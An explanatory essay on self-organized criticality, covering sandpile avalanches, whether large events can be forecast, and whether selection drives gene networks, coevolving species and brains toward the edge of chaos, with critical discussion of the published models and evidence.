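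### The branching ratio

The branching ratio σ of an avalanche is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. The first event triggers σ others on average, those trigger σ² in total, and so on. If σ is below 1, the mean size of an avalanche is

1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + … = 1 / (1 − σ)

The mean avalanche size is 2 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. At the critical point, σ = 1, every avalanche still ends, but the mean size is infinite. Above 1, some avalanches never end.

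The mean is a poor guide to the size of a typical avalanche near that point. Suppose each of a toppling site's four neighbours topples with probability σ/4, independently of the others. At σ = 0.99, about 32% of avalanches then stop after one toppling, so the mean of 100 must come from much larger ones. Forecasts of the mean also become sensitive to small errors in σ. A forecaster who estimates σ as 0.98 when it is 0.99 will predict a mean of 50 instead of 100.

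The formula assumes that the chains an avalanche splits into do not affect each other. *Generalised Sandpile Dynamics on Artificial and Real-World Directed Networks* notes that this assumption makes the branching process a mean-field approximation. On a grid the chains do interact. In the nine-site example, two sites sent grains back to the middle.

In the mean-field case, avalanche sizes at the critical point follow a power law with exponent −3/2. The model of learning agents under selection in the first section has the same exponent. A branching process produces this exponent without learning or selection, so the exponent alone is not evidence that either one brought the agents to a critical state.

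The original sandpile has more complicated statistics. Physicists split its avalanches into waves, in each of which a site topples at most once. Fey and colleagues note that the waves follow power laws, but complete avalanches seem to need a range of exponents. *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (2026) reviews numerical evidence that a single exponent describes the number of sites that topple, but not the total number of topplings.

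### Why this is not the edge of chaos

The boundary in a sandpile, between avalanches that die out and avalanches that run away, is different from the edge of chaos, which separates systems in which small differences fade from those in which they grow. A sandpile doesn't amplify small differences the way a chaotic system does.

The abelian property makes it possible to work out the effect of one extra grain exactly. Suppose two identical piles receive the same grains in the same places, except that the second gets one extra grain at the start. The order of topplings doesn't affect the resulting pile, so the extra grain could just as well have arrived last. At any later time, the second pile is exactly what the first would become if someone dropped the extra grain on it at that moment.

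The two piles therefore never differ by more than the effect of one added grain. The difference can be large at a step when the extra grain would set off a big avalanche, but it does not tend to grow in the long run. A forecaster who knows where every new grain will land can predict the pile about as well after a million steps as after a hundred, which is impossible in a chaotic system. If the forecaster doesn't know where the grains will land, each step adds a new error.

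Sandpiles also do no useful computing unless someone arranges the grains to do so. Langton's and Packard's reasons for expecting adaptive systems to be near a transition therefore don't apply to a sandpile, which reaches its critical state as grains are slowly added and others fall off.

Self-organized criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems to reach a critical state without anyone tuning a parameter, has often been discussed together with the edge of chaos. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) introduces it alongside "life at the edge of chaos" and argues that criticality can matter in biology only if systems evolve into a critical state from many different starting points. Sandpiles do this, and Bak applied self-organized criticality to evolving species in the Bak–Sneppen model, covered in the next section. But the fact that sandpiles reach a critical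 state gives no reason to think organisms benefit from being in one.

### Whether the pile needs no tuning

A magnet is critical only at one exact temperature. In *How self-organized criticality works*, Vespignani and Zapperi argue that sandpiles, which seemed to need no such tuning, have parameters that must be tuned to zero.

One is the feeding rate. Each new grain must land after the last avalanche ends, so feeding must be infinitely slow compared with toppling. This is easy in a simulation, because the program checks the whole grid for unstable sites before it adds a grain. In an experiment, grains arrive at some rate above zero. If they arrive too fast, avalanches overlap, and eventually some part of the pile is always toppling.

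The other parameter is the rate at which grains are lost inside the pile. If a grain has a 1% chance of vanishing each time it moves, a toppling, which moves four grains, destroys 0.04 grains on average. No more grains can vanish than are added, so the average avalanche is at most 1/0.04 = 25 topplings per added grain, however large the pile is. In simulations, such losses also introduced a characteristic length and destroyed the critical behaviour.

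Vespignani and Zapperi also discuss a forest-fire model in which trees grow slowly and lightning occasionally sets one alight. The number of trees is not conserved, but the model still needs trees to grow far more slowly than fire spreads, and lightning to be far rarer than tree growth.

Vespignani and Zapperi acknowledge that tuning a parameter to zero is easier than tuning it to some other value. A very slow feeding rate is still very slow when doubled, so the pile stays near its critical point, whereas doubling the temperature of a magnet at its critical point destroys its critical behaviour. Systems that build up stress slowly and release it quickly, as earthquake faults do, could therefore stay close to criticality without precise adjustment. The phrase "without tuning" is fair if it means that no precise value is needed, but the two time scales must still be well separated, and they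 are not in an economy that receives new shocks before the old ones have played out.

Vespignani and Zapperi also object to the word "self-organization". Any system whose parameters are set to their critical values will move to the critical state from an ordinary starting point, and nobody would call such a system self-organized.

Fey and colleagues tested whether adding and losing grains brings the pile to exactly the density where activity becomes self-sustaining. To find that threshold, they used a grid whose opposite edges join, so that no grain could fall off. They added grains one at a time until a single avalanche made every site topple at least once. After that, a closed pile of this kind never comes to rest. On grids up to 16,384 sites wide, the threshold was 2.125288 grains per site.

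The ordinary pile, with open edges, settles at an average of 17/8 = 2.125 grains per site. Other researchers had confirmed this value to twelve decimal places. The difference is only about 0.014%, but hundreds of times larger than the statistical error.

On other networks the gap can be much larger:

| Network | Density of the driven pile | Threshold of the closed pile |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 |
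| Square grid | 2.125 | 2.125288 |
| Ring with doubled links | 2.5 | 2.496608 |
| Every site linked to every other (n sites) | about n/2 | about n |

Fey and colleagues proved that on the ring with doubled links, where a toppling site sends two grains to each of its two neighbours, almost every added grain stays in the pile up to the threshold. Beyond it, the pile loses a substantial share of the added grains, but its density still rises slowly. After 3 grains per site have been added, the density is about 2.4988, slightly below its final value of 2.5.

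The threshold marks a transition in the driven pile, but the pile keeps changing after crossing it. Fey and colleagues conclude that driven piles have a family of critical states. The ordinary sandpile still reaches a state with avalanches of all sizes, but adding and losing grains does not hold it exactly at the closed pile's threshold. Some researchers suggested to them that it might do so in sandpiles with random toppling, which they had not tested.

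### Piles of real grains

The model describes real sand poorly. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* notes that the number at a site corresponds loosely to the local slope of a pile rather than its height. Vespignani and Zapperi report that physicists soon found self-organized criticality "hardly applicable" to granular matter, with a rice pile as the one exception.

A pile of steel beads can also look critical. Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, dropped 4-millimetre beads one at a time between two upright glass plates. The beads landed on a base row of beads glued in place with random gaps. They photographed the pile a few seconds after each drop. The experiment ran for more than 310 hours and 55,000 drops, and the pile held about 3,300 beads on average.

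An avalanche's size was the number of beads that moved between two photographs. The sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.6 over most of a thousandfold range. This shows that a real pile can have the predicted kind of scaling, but only in a setup that separated feeding from toppling and kept the pile almost flat between two plates, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a heap of sand on a beach.

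### Whether large avalanches come without warning

Ramos and colleagues describe a common belief that avalanches with a power-law distribution are inherently unpredictable. The argument is that any small avalanche at a critical point can grow into a large one, so nothing beforehand shows which ones will. Some researchers have applied this argument to earthquakes.

The argument has a gap because a power law describes how often avalanches of each size happen, not whether their sizes depend on the state of the pile. A large avalanche can drain a region of grains and make another large one there less likely for a while. Forecasters can look for such dependence and issue an alarm when conditions seem dangerous.

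Judging an alarm means comparing the share of large events it catches with the share of time it is on. An alarm that is on at random 20% of the time will catch about 20% of large events. Pepke and Carlson, in *Predictability of self-organizing systems*, used this method on computer models related to earthquakes. Their best signal was the number of different sites that had recently slipped. The table shows their results for two of these models next to the bead pile.

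| System | Signal for the alarm | Time alarm is on | Large events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of blocks dragged over a rough surface (Pepke and Carlson) | Many different blocks have slipped | 8% of space and time | 90% |
| Grid model that loses stress at each slip (Pepke and Carlson) | Few different sites have slipped | about 20% | 90% |
| Bead pile (Ramos and colleagues) | Beads more disordered than 50 drops earlier | 51% | 62% |
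| Bead pile (Ramos and colleagues) | The same, plus an alarm for 12 drops after each large avalanche | 50% | 65% |

The first two results are impressive, but neither system is clearly critical. The chain of blocks organizes itself without becoming critical, since its large events have a characteristic size. Researchers have debated whether the grid model would be critical at infinite size, because it loses stress whenever a site slips. On the original sandpile, Pepke and Carlson's alarms beat chance by much less.

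Pepke and Carlson suspected two reasons why the sandpile was harder to predict. It receives grains at random sites, while the more predictable models increase stress evenly and contain no randomness. It also conserves its grains except at the edge. When Pepke and Carlson made the grid model lose less stress, its large events became harder to predict, although they remained easier to predict than the sandpile's even when it lost none. This fits the idea that forecasting is harder nearer to criticality, but they compared only a few models, and other differences between those models could explain the result.

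In the bead pile, the timing of earlier large avalanches did little to predict the next one. Avalanches that moved more than 100 beads happened about once every 26 drops, at intervals that looked random. The arrangement of the beads was a better predictor. Ramos and colleagues drew a cell around each bead and measured how far its shape departed from the regular hexagons of a tightly packed pile. This disorder rose for about 50 drops before a large avalanche. An alarm based on it was only modestly better than chance, but the researchers expected pattern-recognition methods to improve it. The results also show that not every small avalanche in this pile can become a large one, since large ones need a suitable internal structure.

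### Whether the warnings survive in larger systems

A finite pile is never exactly at a critical point, because its edge limits the size of its avalanches. Some warning signs of large avalanches might therefore exist only because of the edge and disappear in larger piles. Garber and Kantz (2008), in *Finite-size effects on the statistics of extreme events in the BTW model*, found that large avalanches in finite piles of the original type are not independent events occurring at purely random times. Sapozhnikov, Shapoval and Shnirman (2024) describe a period of inactivity before extreme events as an established finding and use it to compare forecasts across piles of different sizes.

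Forecasting works much better in the Manna model, a sandpile in which a site with two or more grains sends two of them to randomly chosen neighbours. According to *Universal predictability of large avalanches in the Manna sandpile model*, the predictable avalanches are those so large that the pile's limited size affects how often they happen, which puts them beyond the power law. Before these avalanches, the pile becomes overloaded and stress gathers in clusters.

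Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, measured how much of the ability to predict extreme avalanches comes from the number of grains alone. On their largest grid, 128 by 128 sites, they counted an avalanche as extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings, or 13 per site. They scored each predictor by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen state that preceded an extreme avalanche higher than a randomly chosen quiet state, so guessing would score 0.5.

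Predictions from the density of grains alone scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on grids of three sizes. Adding the contrast in load between the centre and the edges raised the score to between 0.985 and 0.996. Among states with exactly the same number of grains, the contrast alone still scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Before an extreme avalanche, the centre was usually more overloaded than normal. The researchers suggest that avalanches starting there can grow larger because they have farther to travel before grains fall off, but they did not test this.

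Extreme avalanches are so rare that a forecast with these high scores can still give mostly false alarms. On the largest grid there were 1,309 in 500 million steps, or one in about 380,000. When the forecast used both numbers, the share of extremes it missed and the share of quiet states that set off false alarms added up to 0.059. If half of that were false alarms, the alarm would be on for about 15 million steps, and only one in roughly 12,000 of them would bring an extreme avalanche. An alarm would raise the estimated risk about thirtyfold but would not pinpoint when the avalanche will come.

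Orzechowski and colleagues studied grids only up to 128 sites wide, so their results do not settle whether the warning would still appear in an infinite pile. The results also leave open whether the same signals work in the original sandpile, where toppling is not random.

Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, gives an exact answer for a simpler model. Grains enter at the top of the grid and move only downward, and each site topples at most once per avalanche. An alarm based on the pile's density had some skill at predicting large avalanches on small grids but none in the limit of infinite size.

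An alarm based on timing did better. Shah counted the grains falling out through a narrow window at the bottom and switched the alarm off for a while after each large outflow, because that part of the pile had just emptied. The alarm performed equally well for piles 144, 256 and 400 sites high, and Shah's calculations show that it keeps some skill at infinite size. When Shah counted large events anywhere in a wide pile, the skill almost vanished, because large avalanches far apart are unrelated.

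Large events in critical systems can have warning signs, but how good those signs are depends on the model and on what the forecaster measures and where. The original sandpile, the best-known example of self-organized criticality, is among the hardest to forecast from such signs.

### Whether there is a shortcut

A forecaster who knew the number of grains on every site and where the next grain would land could predict the next avalanche by running the sandpile's rule. Moore and Nilsson found in *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles* that whether a shortcut could be much faster depends on the number of dimensions.

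In one dimension a site topples when it has two grains, and it gives one to each side. Here is a row before and after an avalanche:

```
before   0 1 1 1 1 2 1 1 1 0
after    1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1
```

Each toppling moves one grain left and one grain right, so the sum of the grains' positions does not change. The avalanche fills the empty sites at positions 1 and 10, and the 2 was at position 6, so the new empty site must be at 1 + 10 − 6 = 5. A forecaster can repeat this calculation for each 2 in a longer row to find the final state without simulating any topplings. A row of 1,000 sites with two grains each takes more than 83 million topplings to settle, but this method needs only 1,000 steps, each with a quick search through a list of empty sites.

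In three or more dimensions, Moore and Nilsson proved that predicting the final state is P-complete, like predicting rule 110, so a drastic shortcut almost certainly doesn't exist. Their proof builds logic circuits out of grains. In three dimensions, a site topples at six grains. Toppling one end of a line of sites with five grains each sets off the whole line, so the line acts as a wire that can carry one signal. Where three wires meet, a site with five grains topples when either of two incoming wires does, which makes an OR gate. A site with four grains topples only when both do, which makes an AND gate.

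Moore and Nilsson left open the two-dimensional case, which includes the original sandpile. The three-dimensional proof fails in two dimensions because wires in a planar circuit cannot easily cross. The one-dimensional shortcut also fails, because avalanches can cover regions of too many different shapes. *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices* (2019) surveys the related problem of predicting whether a given site will ever topple.

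As with rule 110, the proof for three dimensions covers only the worst case, because it relies on carefully arranged piles in which a few wires and gates run through empty space. Piles grown from randomly placed grains might be much easier to predict. Moore and Nilsson acknowledge this limit, but they think the proof shows that a sandpile's final state depends on its history in a way that no simple formula can capture.

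## Later models of selection and the evidence from living systems

A sandpile gains nothing from being critical, but some researchers argue that living things benefit from being near the boundary between order and chaos, so selection moves them there. They give three main reasons.

One argument is that the boundary lets a system respond without being fragile. A cell has to keep working when a few molecules are out of place, but it also has to react when its food changes. Balleza, Alvarez-Buylla and colleagues (2008), in *Critical Dynamics in Genetic Regulatory Networks*, argue that systems at the boundary can do both. In an ordered gene network a signal dies out, while in a chaotic one any small disturbance can change the whole network's behavior. Villani, Magrì and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Always-Critical Networks*, treat evolution's preference for intermediate regimes as a possible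 principle for almost all organisms.

*The window at the edge of chaos in a simple model* (2007) gives speed as another reason, arguing that systems at the edge find suitable new states very quickly when their environment changes, and that selection favours them for it. But selection acts on organisms' current fitness. Fast adaptation is an advantage only over many generations, when some lineages survive changes that eliminate others, so the argument holds only if the environment keeps changing.

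The last reason concerns species that evolve together. None can improve if all are locked into their present forms, and none stays well adapted for long if each one's changes constantly upset the others. They might therefore do best, and settle, somewhere between these states.

None of the three reasons explains how a population would find the boundary and stay there. *Living on the edge of chaos* (2010) points out that in many systems the edge takes up only isolated points in parameter space, and that the mechanism that would hold an evolving system there is unclear.

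### Shalizi's objection and two replies

Shalizi's *The Edge of Chaos* objects that selection rewards useful actions, not information flow or flexibility as such. This objection affects the first two reasons most, because both assume that selection rewards a general ability.

One possible reply is that selection for useful action indirectly selects for information, because an organism that represents its surroundings accurately can act on them better. But a bacterium needs very little information to decide whether to digest lactose, so this reply supports evolution toward the edge of chaos only for organisms that face many different situations.

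The other reply is that Shalizi is right about what selection rewards, but that selection for ordinary things, such as keeping a working cell type intact, could still produce networks near the boundary as a by-product. Computer models can test this, since their designers can select for something other than information flow and see whether the population moves toward the boundary.

### Two models of coevolution

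Stuart Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen modelled coevolution in 1991 with coupled fitness landscapes. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype, and a species climbs it one mutation at a time. The model works as follows:

1. Each species has N genes, and each gene is 0 or 1.
2. Each gene contributes a number between 0 and 1 to fitness. The number depends on the gene itself, on K other genes of the same species and on C genes in each partner species. The computer draws a random number for every combination.
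3. The fitness of a species is the average of its genes' contributions.
4. A species tries changing one gene and keeps the change if its fitness rises.
5. The change also alters the contributions of any partner genes that depend on it, so the partners' landscapes change shape.

K controls how rugged a landscape is. At K = 0 each gene has one best state regardless of the species' other genes, so the landscape has a single peak. With ten genes and K = 9, changing one gene replaces all ten fitness contributions, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all ten of its neighbours, which has probability 1/11, so the 1,024 genotypes include about 93 peaks on average.

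When landscapes are rugged, every species soon reaches a nearby peak and the ecosystem freezes in a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no species can gain by changing alone. When landscapes are smooth and strongly coupled, a change in one species moves its partners' peaks, so the species never stop adapting.

Fitness is lower at both extremes. Species on very rugged landscapes can get stuck on one of many low peaks, and species that keep chasing moving peaks rarely reach one. Kauffman and Johnsen found the highest sustained fitness between these extremes, where equilibria only just formed. In this state, disturbances could set off avalanches of change of all sizes.

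This result suggests an advantage to being at the boundary, but selection doesn't act on the average fitness of an ecosystem. It would move species there only if each one increased its own fitness by shifting its K in that direction. Kauffman and Johnsen suggested that selection might tune landscapes in this way, which is a further hypothesis about the model's parameters.

In Per Bak and Kim Sneppen's model of 1993, by contrast, no one has to set K. The species stand in a ring, and each has a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step the species with the lowest fitness gives way to a new one with a new random fitness. Its two neighbours also get new random values, because they depended on it. Here are two steps with six species:

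```
start    0.42  0.81  0.13  0.67  0.55  0.90
step 1   0.42  0.36  0.74  0.29  0.55  0.90
step 2   0.42  0.36  0.08  0.95  0.61  0.90
```

The third species is the least fit at the start, so the second, third and fourth get new fitness values. The second falls from 0.81 to 0.36 only because its neighbour disappeared. The fourth is then the least fit, so the next replacement centres one place to the right.

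On a long ring, after many steps, almost all species have a fitness above about 0.67. Whenever one drops below this threshold, a burst of replacements follows until all are above it again, and the burst sizes follow a power law.

The threshold is easiest to explain when the two affected species are chosen at random from a very large population. A species counts as weak if its fitness is below some value f. Each step removes one weak species and draws three new fitness values, of which 3f on average are below f. Weak species therefore dwindle if f is below 1/3 and multiply if it is above, so the threshold is 1/3, where the branching ratio 3f equals 1. On the ring, the neighbours are often weak already, so weak species multiply less easily and the threshold is higher.

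If a random species were replaced at each step instead of the least fit, the fitness values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no threshold. So a crude form of selection causes the critical state here. But no species is fitter because the ecosystem is critical, and a new species inherits nothing from the one it replaces. As in a sandpile, the threshold separates bursts that die out from bursts that grow, not order from chaos.

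*Self-organized Criticality in Living Systems* (Adami, 1995) looked for the same signs in Tierra, a virtual world of self-replicating computer programs that mutate and compete. The fluctuations in fitness and the waiting times followed power laws. Adami interpreted them as self-organized criticality, with "avalanches of invention" driving adaptation. The programs inherit their features, unlike the species on Bak and Sneppen's ring, but power laws alone cannot establish that a system is at a critical point.

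### Boolean networks

Most of the evidence about cells comes from Boolean networks, which Kauffman proposed as models of gene regulation. A Boolean network resembles a cellular automaton without a grid. Each node represents a gene that is on or off and has its own input genes and rule table. Since the number of possible states is finite, the network always ends in a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Modellers call these attractors and treat each one as a cell type or a stable condition of a cell.

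The sensitivity s of a network is the average number of genes that differ after one step if a single gene is flipped. Suppose each gene has K inputs on average, and each entry in the rule tables is 1 with probability p. Flipping an input makes the rule use a different entry, and two entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Therefore

s = 2Kp(1 − p)

The sensitivity, s, works like a branching ratio. In a very large random network, changes die out if s is below 1 and spread if s is above 1, so the boundary is at s = 1. When p = 1/2, this boundary falls at two inputs per gene.

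### Networks that reach the boundary without a task

Liu and Bassler (2006), in *Emergent Criticality from Co-evolution in Random Boolean Networks*, let networks rewire themselves. They ran a network until it reached an attractor, then picked a gene at random. If the gene never changed during the attractor, it gained an input, and if it changed, it lost one. They then drew new random rules and repeated the procedure.

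Networks of 30 genes ended up with an average of 3.06 inputs per gene, whether they had started with two, three, four or five. The average was lower in larger networks, falling towards 2 roughly as 2 + 2.5/N^0.264 for N genes. If that trend continued, a network would need about 200,000 genes to get within 0.1 of the boundary at 2. Liu and Bassler compare their results with yeast, whose network of 3,420 genes has 2.1 inputs per gene, fairly close to the 2.3 or so that their formula gives for that size.

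The rule moves networks away from both order and chaos. Ordered networks gain links because most of their genes never change, and chaotic networks lose links because most of their genes are active. This happens without selection among networks, since they don't compete or have to perform any task. Liu and Bassler interpret the rule as selection pressure on individual genes, but they do not model how such pressure would arise.

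### Networks that evolve to solve tasks

Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues (2011), in *Emergent Criticality Through Adaptive Information Processing in Boolean Networks*, came closer to repeating Packard's experiment. They used a genetic algorithm with mutation but no recombination. Each population had 30 networks, which started with one input per gene and evolved for 30,000 generations. Mutations changed rule tables and added or removed links. The networks had to solve one of three tasks, each with three input digits:

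- even-odd: report whether the number of 1s is odd
- full adder: add the three digits and give the answer in binary
- rule 85: report the opposite of one particular digit and ignore the others

On the first two tasks, the average number of inputs approached 2 as the networks grew, but on rule 85, the easiest task, it did not. When Goudarzi and colleagues flipped single genes in high-fitness networks, the change typically neither grew nor shrank at the next step. This improves on Packard's experiment because they measured the evolved systems' behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a parameter.

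They also found that the fitness of the networks in a population varied most near two inputs per gene. Under a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more, so this finding supports the argument that systems at the edge adapt faster.

Goudarzi and colleagues did not report a run without selection. Their rule 85 task partly makes up for this, because the same mutations did not bring networks to the boundary there. The evidence that critical networks are fitter is also limited, because most populations with a perfect solver were near the boundary, but this does not show how often populations away from it would succeed.

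Mitchell and colleagues had failed to reproduce Packard's result on the density task. Goudarzi and colleagues attribute this failure to symmetries of cellular automata that Boolean networks lack. Their explanation is fair, since symmetry favoured λ near 1/2 in that task, but it also implies that the result of such an experiment depends on the kind of system and the task.

### Networks that must keep old states and gain new ones

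The best test of the by-product reply is Torres-Sosa, Huang and Aldana (2012), in *Criticality Is an Emergent Property of Genetic Networks that Exhibit Evolvability*. They evolved a population of 1,000 networks, which started with ten genes each and could grow to 100. Their procedure had four parts:

1. Mutations added or removed links and changed rules. A mutated network survived only if it kept all its previous attractors exactly, down to the state of each gene.
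2. Every 2,000 generations, each network gained a copy of one of its genes, which then mutated.
3. After this duplication, a network survived only if it also had at least one new attractor.
4. When the population needed refilling, networks whose attractors had a more even mix of on and off genes left more copies.

Populations that began ordered, critical or chaotic all converged to a sensitivity of about 1. Most of the change happened in the first 10,000 generations. Without selection, the same mutations produced chaotic networks, so drift cannot explain the result. Thirty further runs gave similar outcomes.

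The evolved networks also had a few genes that controlled many others, as the gene network of *E. coli* does. Torres-Sosa and colleagues had not selected for this, and the control runs did not produce it. When they gave the initial networks one highly connected gene, other genes took over its role during evolution.

None of the selection rules involves information flow or sensitivity, so the experiment is a good answer to Shalizi. However, the rules require a network to be both stable and inventive, which is what defenders of the edge say organisms need. Real organisms can survive without producing a new cell type on schedule, and they can tolerate small changes to an old one. The experiment shows that strict demands for both stability and invention lead networks to the boundary, but how strong those demands are in nature is an empirical question.

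### Agents that represent their surroundings

Hidalgo, Grilli and colleagues (2013), in *Information-based fitness and the emergence of criticality in living systems*, tested the idea that accurate information is a means to fitness. Each agent is a set of on-off genes with a certain probability for every pattern. Its surroundings call for some patterns more often than others, and the agent is fitter the closer its own probabilities match. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

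D = Σ P(pattern) log₂ [P(pattern) / Q(pattern)]

where P is the distribution that the surroundings call for and Q is the agent's. It is the information lost, in bits, by using Q in place of P.

Suppose there are ten genes and two possible situations. In the first, all 1,024 on/off patterns are needed equally often. In the second, the genes must be either all on or all off. An agent that gives every pattern equal probability loses nothing in the first situation but 9 bits in the second. An agent that produces only the all-on and all-off patterns loses an infinite amount in the first, because it gives most of the required patterns no probability. An agent that divides its probability equally between the two situations loses about 1 bit in either.

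In the simplest version of the model, a single parameter determines how strongly an agent's genes tend to agree. The best setting reproduces the average agreement that the surroundings require. At most settings the genes agree either hardly at all or almost completely, and intermediate agreement occurs only in a narrow range around the critical point. Agents in varied surroundings therefore evolved settings near the critical point, while agents in uniform surroundings specialized and were not critical.

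The convergence was more precise when 100 agents had to represent each other. At each step the computer paired two agents at random, and the one that represented the other better was more likely to reproduce. Populations converged on the critical point whether they began ordered, disordered or widely spread. Hidalgo and colleagues explain this by showing that when two agents have slightly different settings, the one closer to the critical point loses less information in representing the other.

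This is the clearest account of why selection might favour the edge, but it relies on agents having few parameters. An organism that can tell which situation it is in can switch between two specialized settings and lose almost nothing in either. *E. coli* does something like this when it makes lactose-digesting enzymes mainly when lactose is available. The critical point in this model also concerns correlations between gene states rather than the growth of small differences over time, so it is not an edge of chaos in the strict sense.

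### How the models do on the four tests

The table applies the four tests for a claim of evolution to the edge.

| Model | Boundary located independently | Control without selection | Fitter at the boundary | More than one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kauffman and Johnsen | Yes, where equilibria begin to form | None in the basic comparison, since K is set in advance | Yes, for the average over the ecosystem | No task |
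| Bak and Sneppen | No, the threshold emerges from the run | Random replacement produces no threshold | No | No task |
| Liu and Bassler | Yes, two inputs per gene | The networks never compete | No fitness | No task |
| Goudarzi and colleagues | Yes, and measured in the evolved networks | Not reported, though the easy task led elsewhere | Successful populations cluster there | Yes, two of three tasks lead there |
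| Torres-Sosa and colleagues | Yes, s = 1 | Yes, it becomes chaotic | Not compared directly | One set of survival rules |
| Hidalgo and colleagues | Yes, from the response to parameter changes | None, though uniform surroundings led elsewhere | Yes, in varied surroundings | Several kinds of surroundings |

None of the models passes all four tests, but the last three pass more than Packard's experiment did. In all three, the systems evolved to the boundary only under certain demands.

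Teuscher, who also worked on the three-task experiment, reads this literature more favourably. In his 2022 review, he writes that researchers have demonstrated adaptation to the edge of chaos in many fields where systems receive some kind of feedback. Feedback is broader than selection, though. Liu and Bassler's networks receive feedback and approach the boundary, but that is not evidence that being there helps them.

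### Measurements in models of real cells

In *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks*, Daniels, Kim and colleagues (2018) calculated the sensitivity of 66 published Boolean models of processes such as cell division, cell death and signalling, in organisms from viruses to humans. The models have between 5 and 321 nodes, and their sensitivities cluster around 1.

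To find out why, the researchers built three sets of random networks for each model. The first set kept only the original's number of links and average bias, and its networks were much more chaotic than the originals. The second also kept every gene's own inputs, outputs and bias, and its values were closer to 1. The third, which came closest to 1, also kept the number of canalizing rules, in which one value of some input fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, as a 0 does in an AND rule. Daniels and colleagues suggest that evolution tunes the interactions of individual genes to make the whole network nearly critical.

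Another explanation does not require criticality to be beneficial. A rule that copies one input has a sensitivity of 1. So does an AND of two inputs, because each input matters only when the other is 1, which is half the time. A rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 has a sensitivity of 2. A rule can have a sensitivity below 1 only if it outputs 1 for less than a quarter or more than three quarters of its input patterns. For example, an AND of three inputs has a sensitivity of 3/4.

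So if selection made genes as insensitive to disturbances as possible, many of them would still have a sensitivity near 1. *Nested canalizing functions minimize sensitivity and simultaneously promote criticality* (2021) reports that real regulatory rules have close to the minimum possible sensitivity, and that gene networks may therefore be near the critical point because of selection for stability. *On Networks and their Applications* (2024) repeats the argument and calls near-criticality "almost" a mathematical necessity. On this account, cells are as stable as their rules allow, rather than balancing stability against flexibility.

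Daniels and colleagues' comparison with random networks cannot distinguish between these explanations. Real networks are less sensitive than random ones, as we would expect whether selection favours stability or the edge of chaos.

### Why another study found the same kind of models far from the edge

Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, studied 72 models from the same database and reached the opposite conclusion. They agree that the average sensitivity, calculated in the usual way, is close to 1, but they interpret it differently.

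Park and colleagues first discuss source nodes, which represent outside signals such as the presence of a nutrient. A source node keeps whatever value it has, so flipping it adds at least one lasting difference to the count, however orderly the rest of the network is. Only nine of the 72 models have no source nodes, and the average is about five per model, whereas most random networks have none. When they flipped only the other nodes, the typical sensitivity fell clearly below 1. In a model of gut microbes, it dropped from about 1 to 0.39.

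They also followed the disturbances for much longer than one step, and in most of the 72 models, disturbances that grew at first later died out. In very large random networks, a disturbance's growth in the first step predicts its later growth, but these models are neither very large nor random. Daniels and colleagues had noted that the critical value of 1 is exact only for infinite networks.

Some of the lasting differences were only differences in timing. In a 14-node model of the plant cell cycle, the original network and the copy with one node flipped ran through the same cycle of 11 states, with one ahead of the other. This made the model look chaotic, because the flip changed more than 1.2 nodes on average after one step and about 1.7 in the long run. Park and colleagues therefore compared the average activity of each node over time, so that two cells at different points in the same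 cycle counted as the same. By this measure, with source nodes held fixed, only two of the 72 models amplified disturbances. In the model where flipping a random internal node changed the final outcome most often, it did so slightly more than 20% of the time.

One of the models, of how *E. coli* digests the sugar arabinose, fits Shalizi's objection well. For 11 of the 12 meaningful combinations of inputs, the inputs alone determine the state the network settles into. This is useful because the network has to react to sugar and ignore everything else.

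Park and colleagues have the better argument about these models, since the edge-of-chaos hypothesis concerns long-run behaviour. But each model covers one process in isolation, and Park and colleagues stress that their work does not conclusively refute the hypothesis. They conjecture that orderly parts could combine into a cell that is closer to critical, because the output of one part can be a source node of another.

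The evidence about whole cells is less direct. Balleza and colleagues found critical responses in genome-wide networks. According to Park and colleagues, two of these networks used experimental data about which genes are connected but random rules for how those genes respond, and the analysis did not separate out differences in timing.

### The critical brain

The critical-brain hypothesis holds that the brain operates near a critical point, where each active neuron activates one other on average and activity spreads in avalanches without overwhelming the network. According to Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018), some physicists have since weakened the claim, arguing that brains perform best near the critical point but not exactly at it.

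The difficulty is to tell whether a brain is critical. Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis, says in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that power laws can arise from random noise. His group relied instead on the exponent relation. Suppose the probability of an avalanche of size s falls as s^−τ, the probability of a duration T falls as T^−α, and the average size of avalanches with duration T grows as T^γ. At a critical point the three exponents should satisfy

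(α − 1) / (τ − 1) = γ

In the mean-field case, τ is 3/2, α is 2 and γ is 2, so both sides of the relation equal 2. Hengen called it the only true signature of criticality so far.

But the relation can hold without criticality. Suppose that durations follow a power law for any reason, and that an avalanche of duration T always has size T^γ. An avalanche is then larger than s exactly when it lasts longer than s^(1/γ), so the two probabilities are equal. The probability of a size above s falls as s^(−(τ−1)), and the probability of a duration above s^(1/γ) falls as s^(−(α−1)/γ). The exponents must therefore match, which gives the relation. Real avalanches of the same duration vary in size, but if they do not vary too much, the same reasoning applies approximately.

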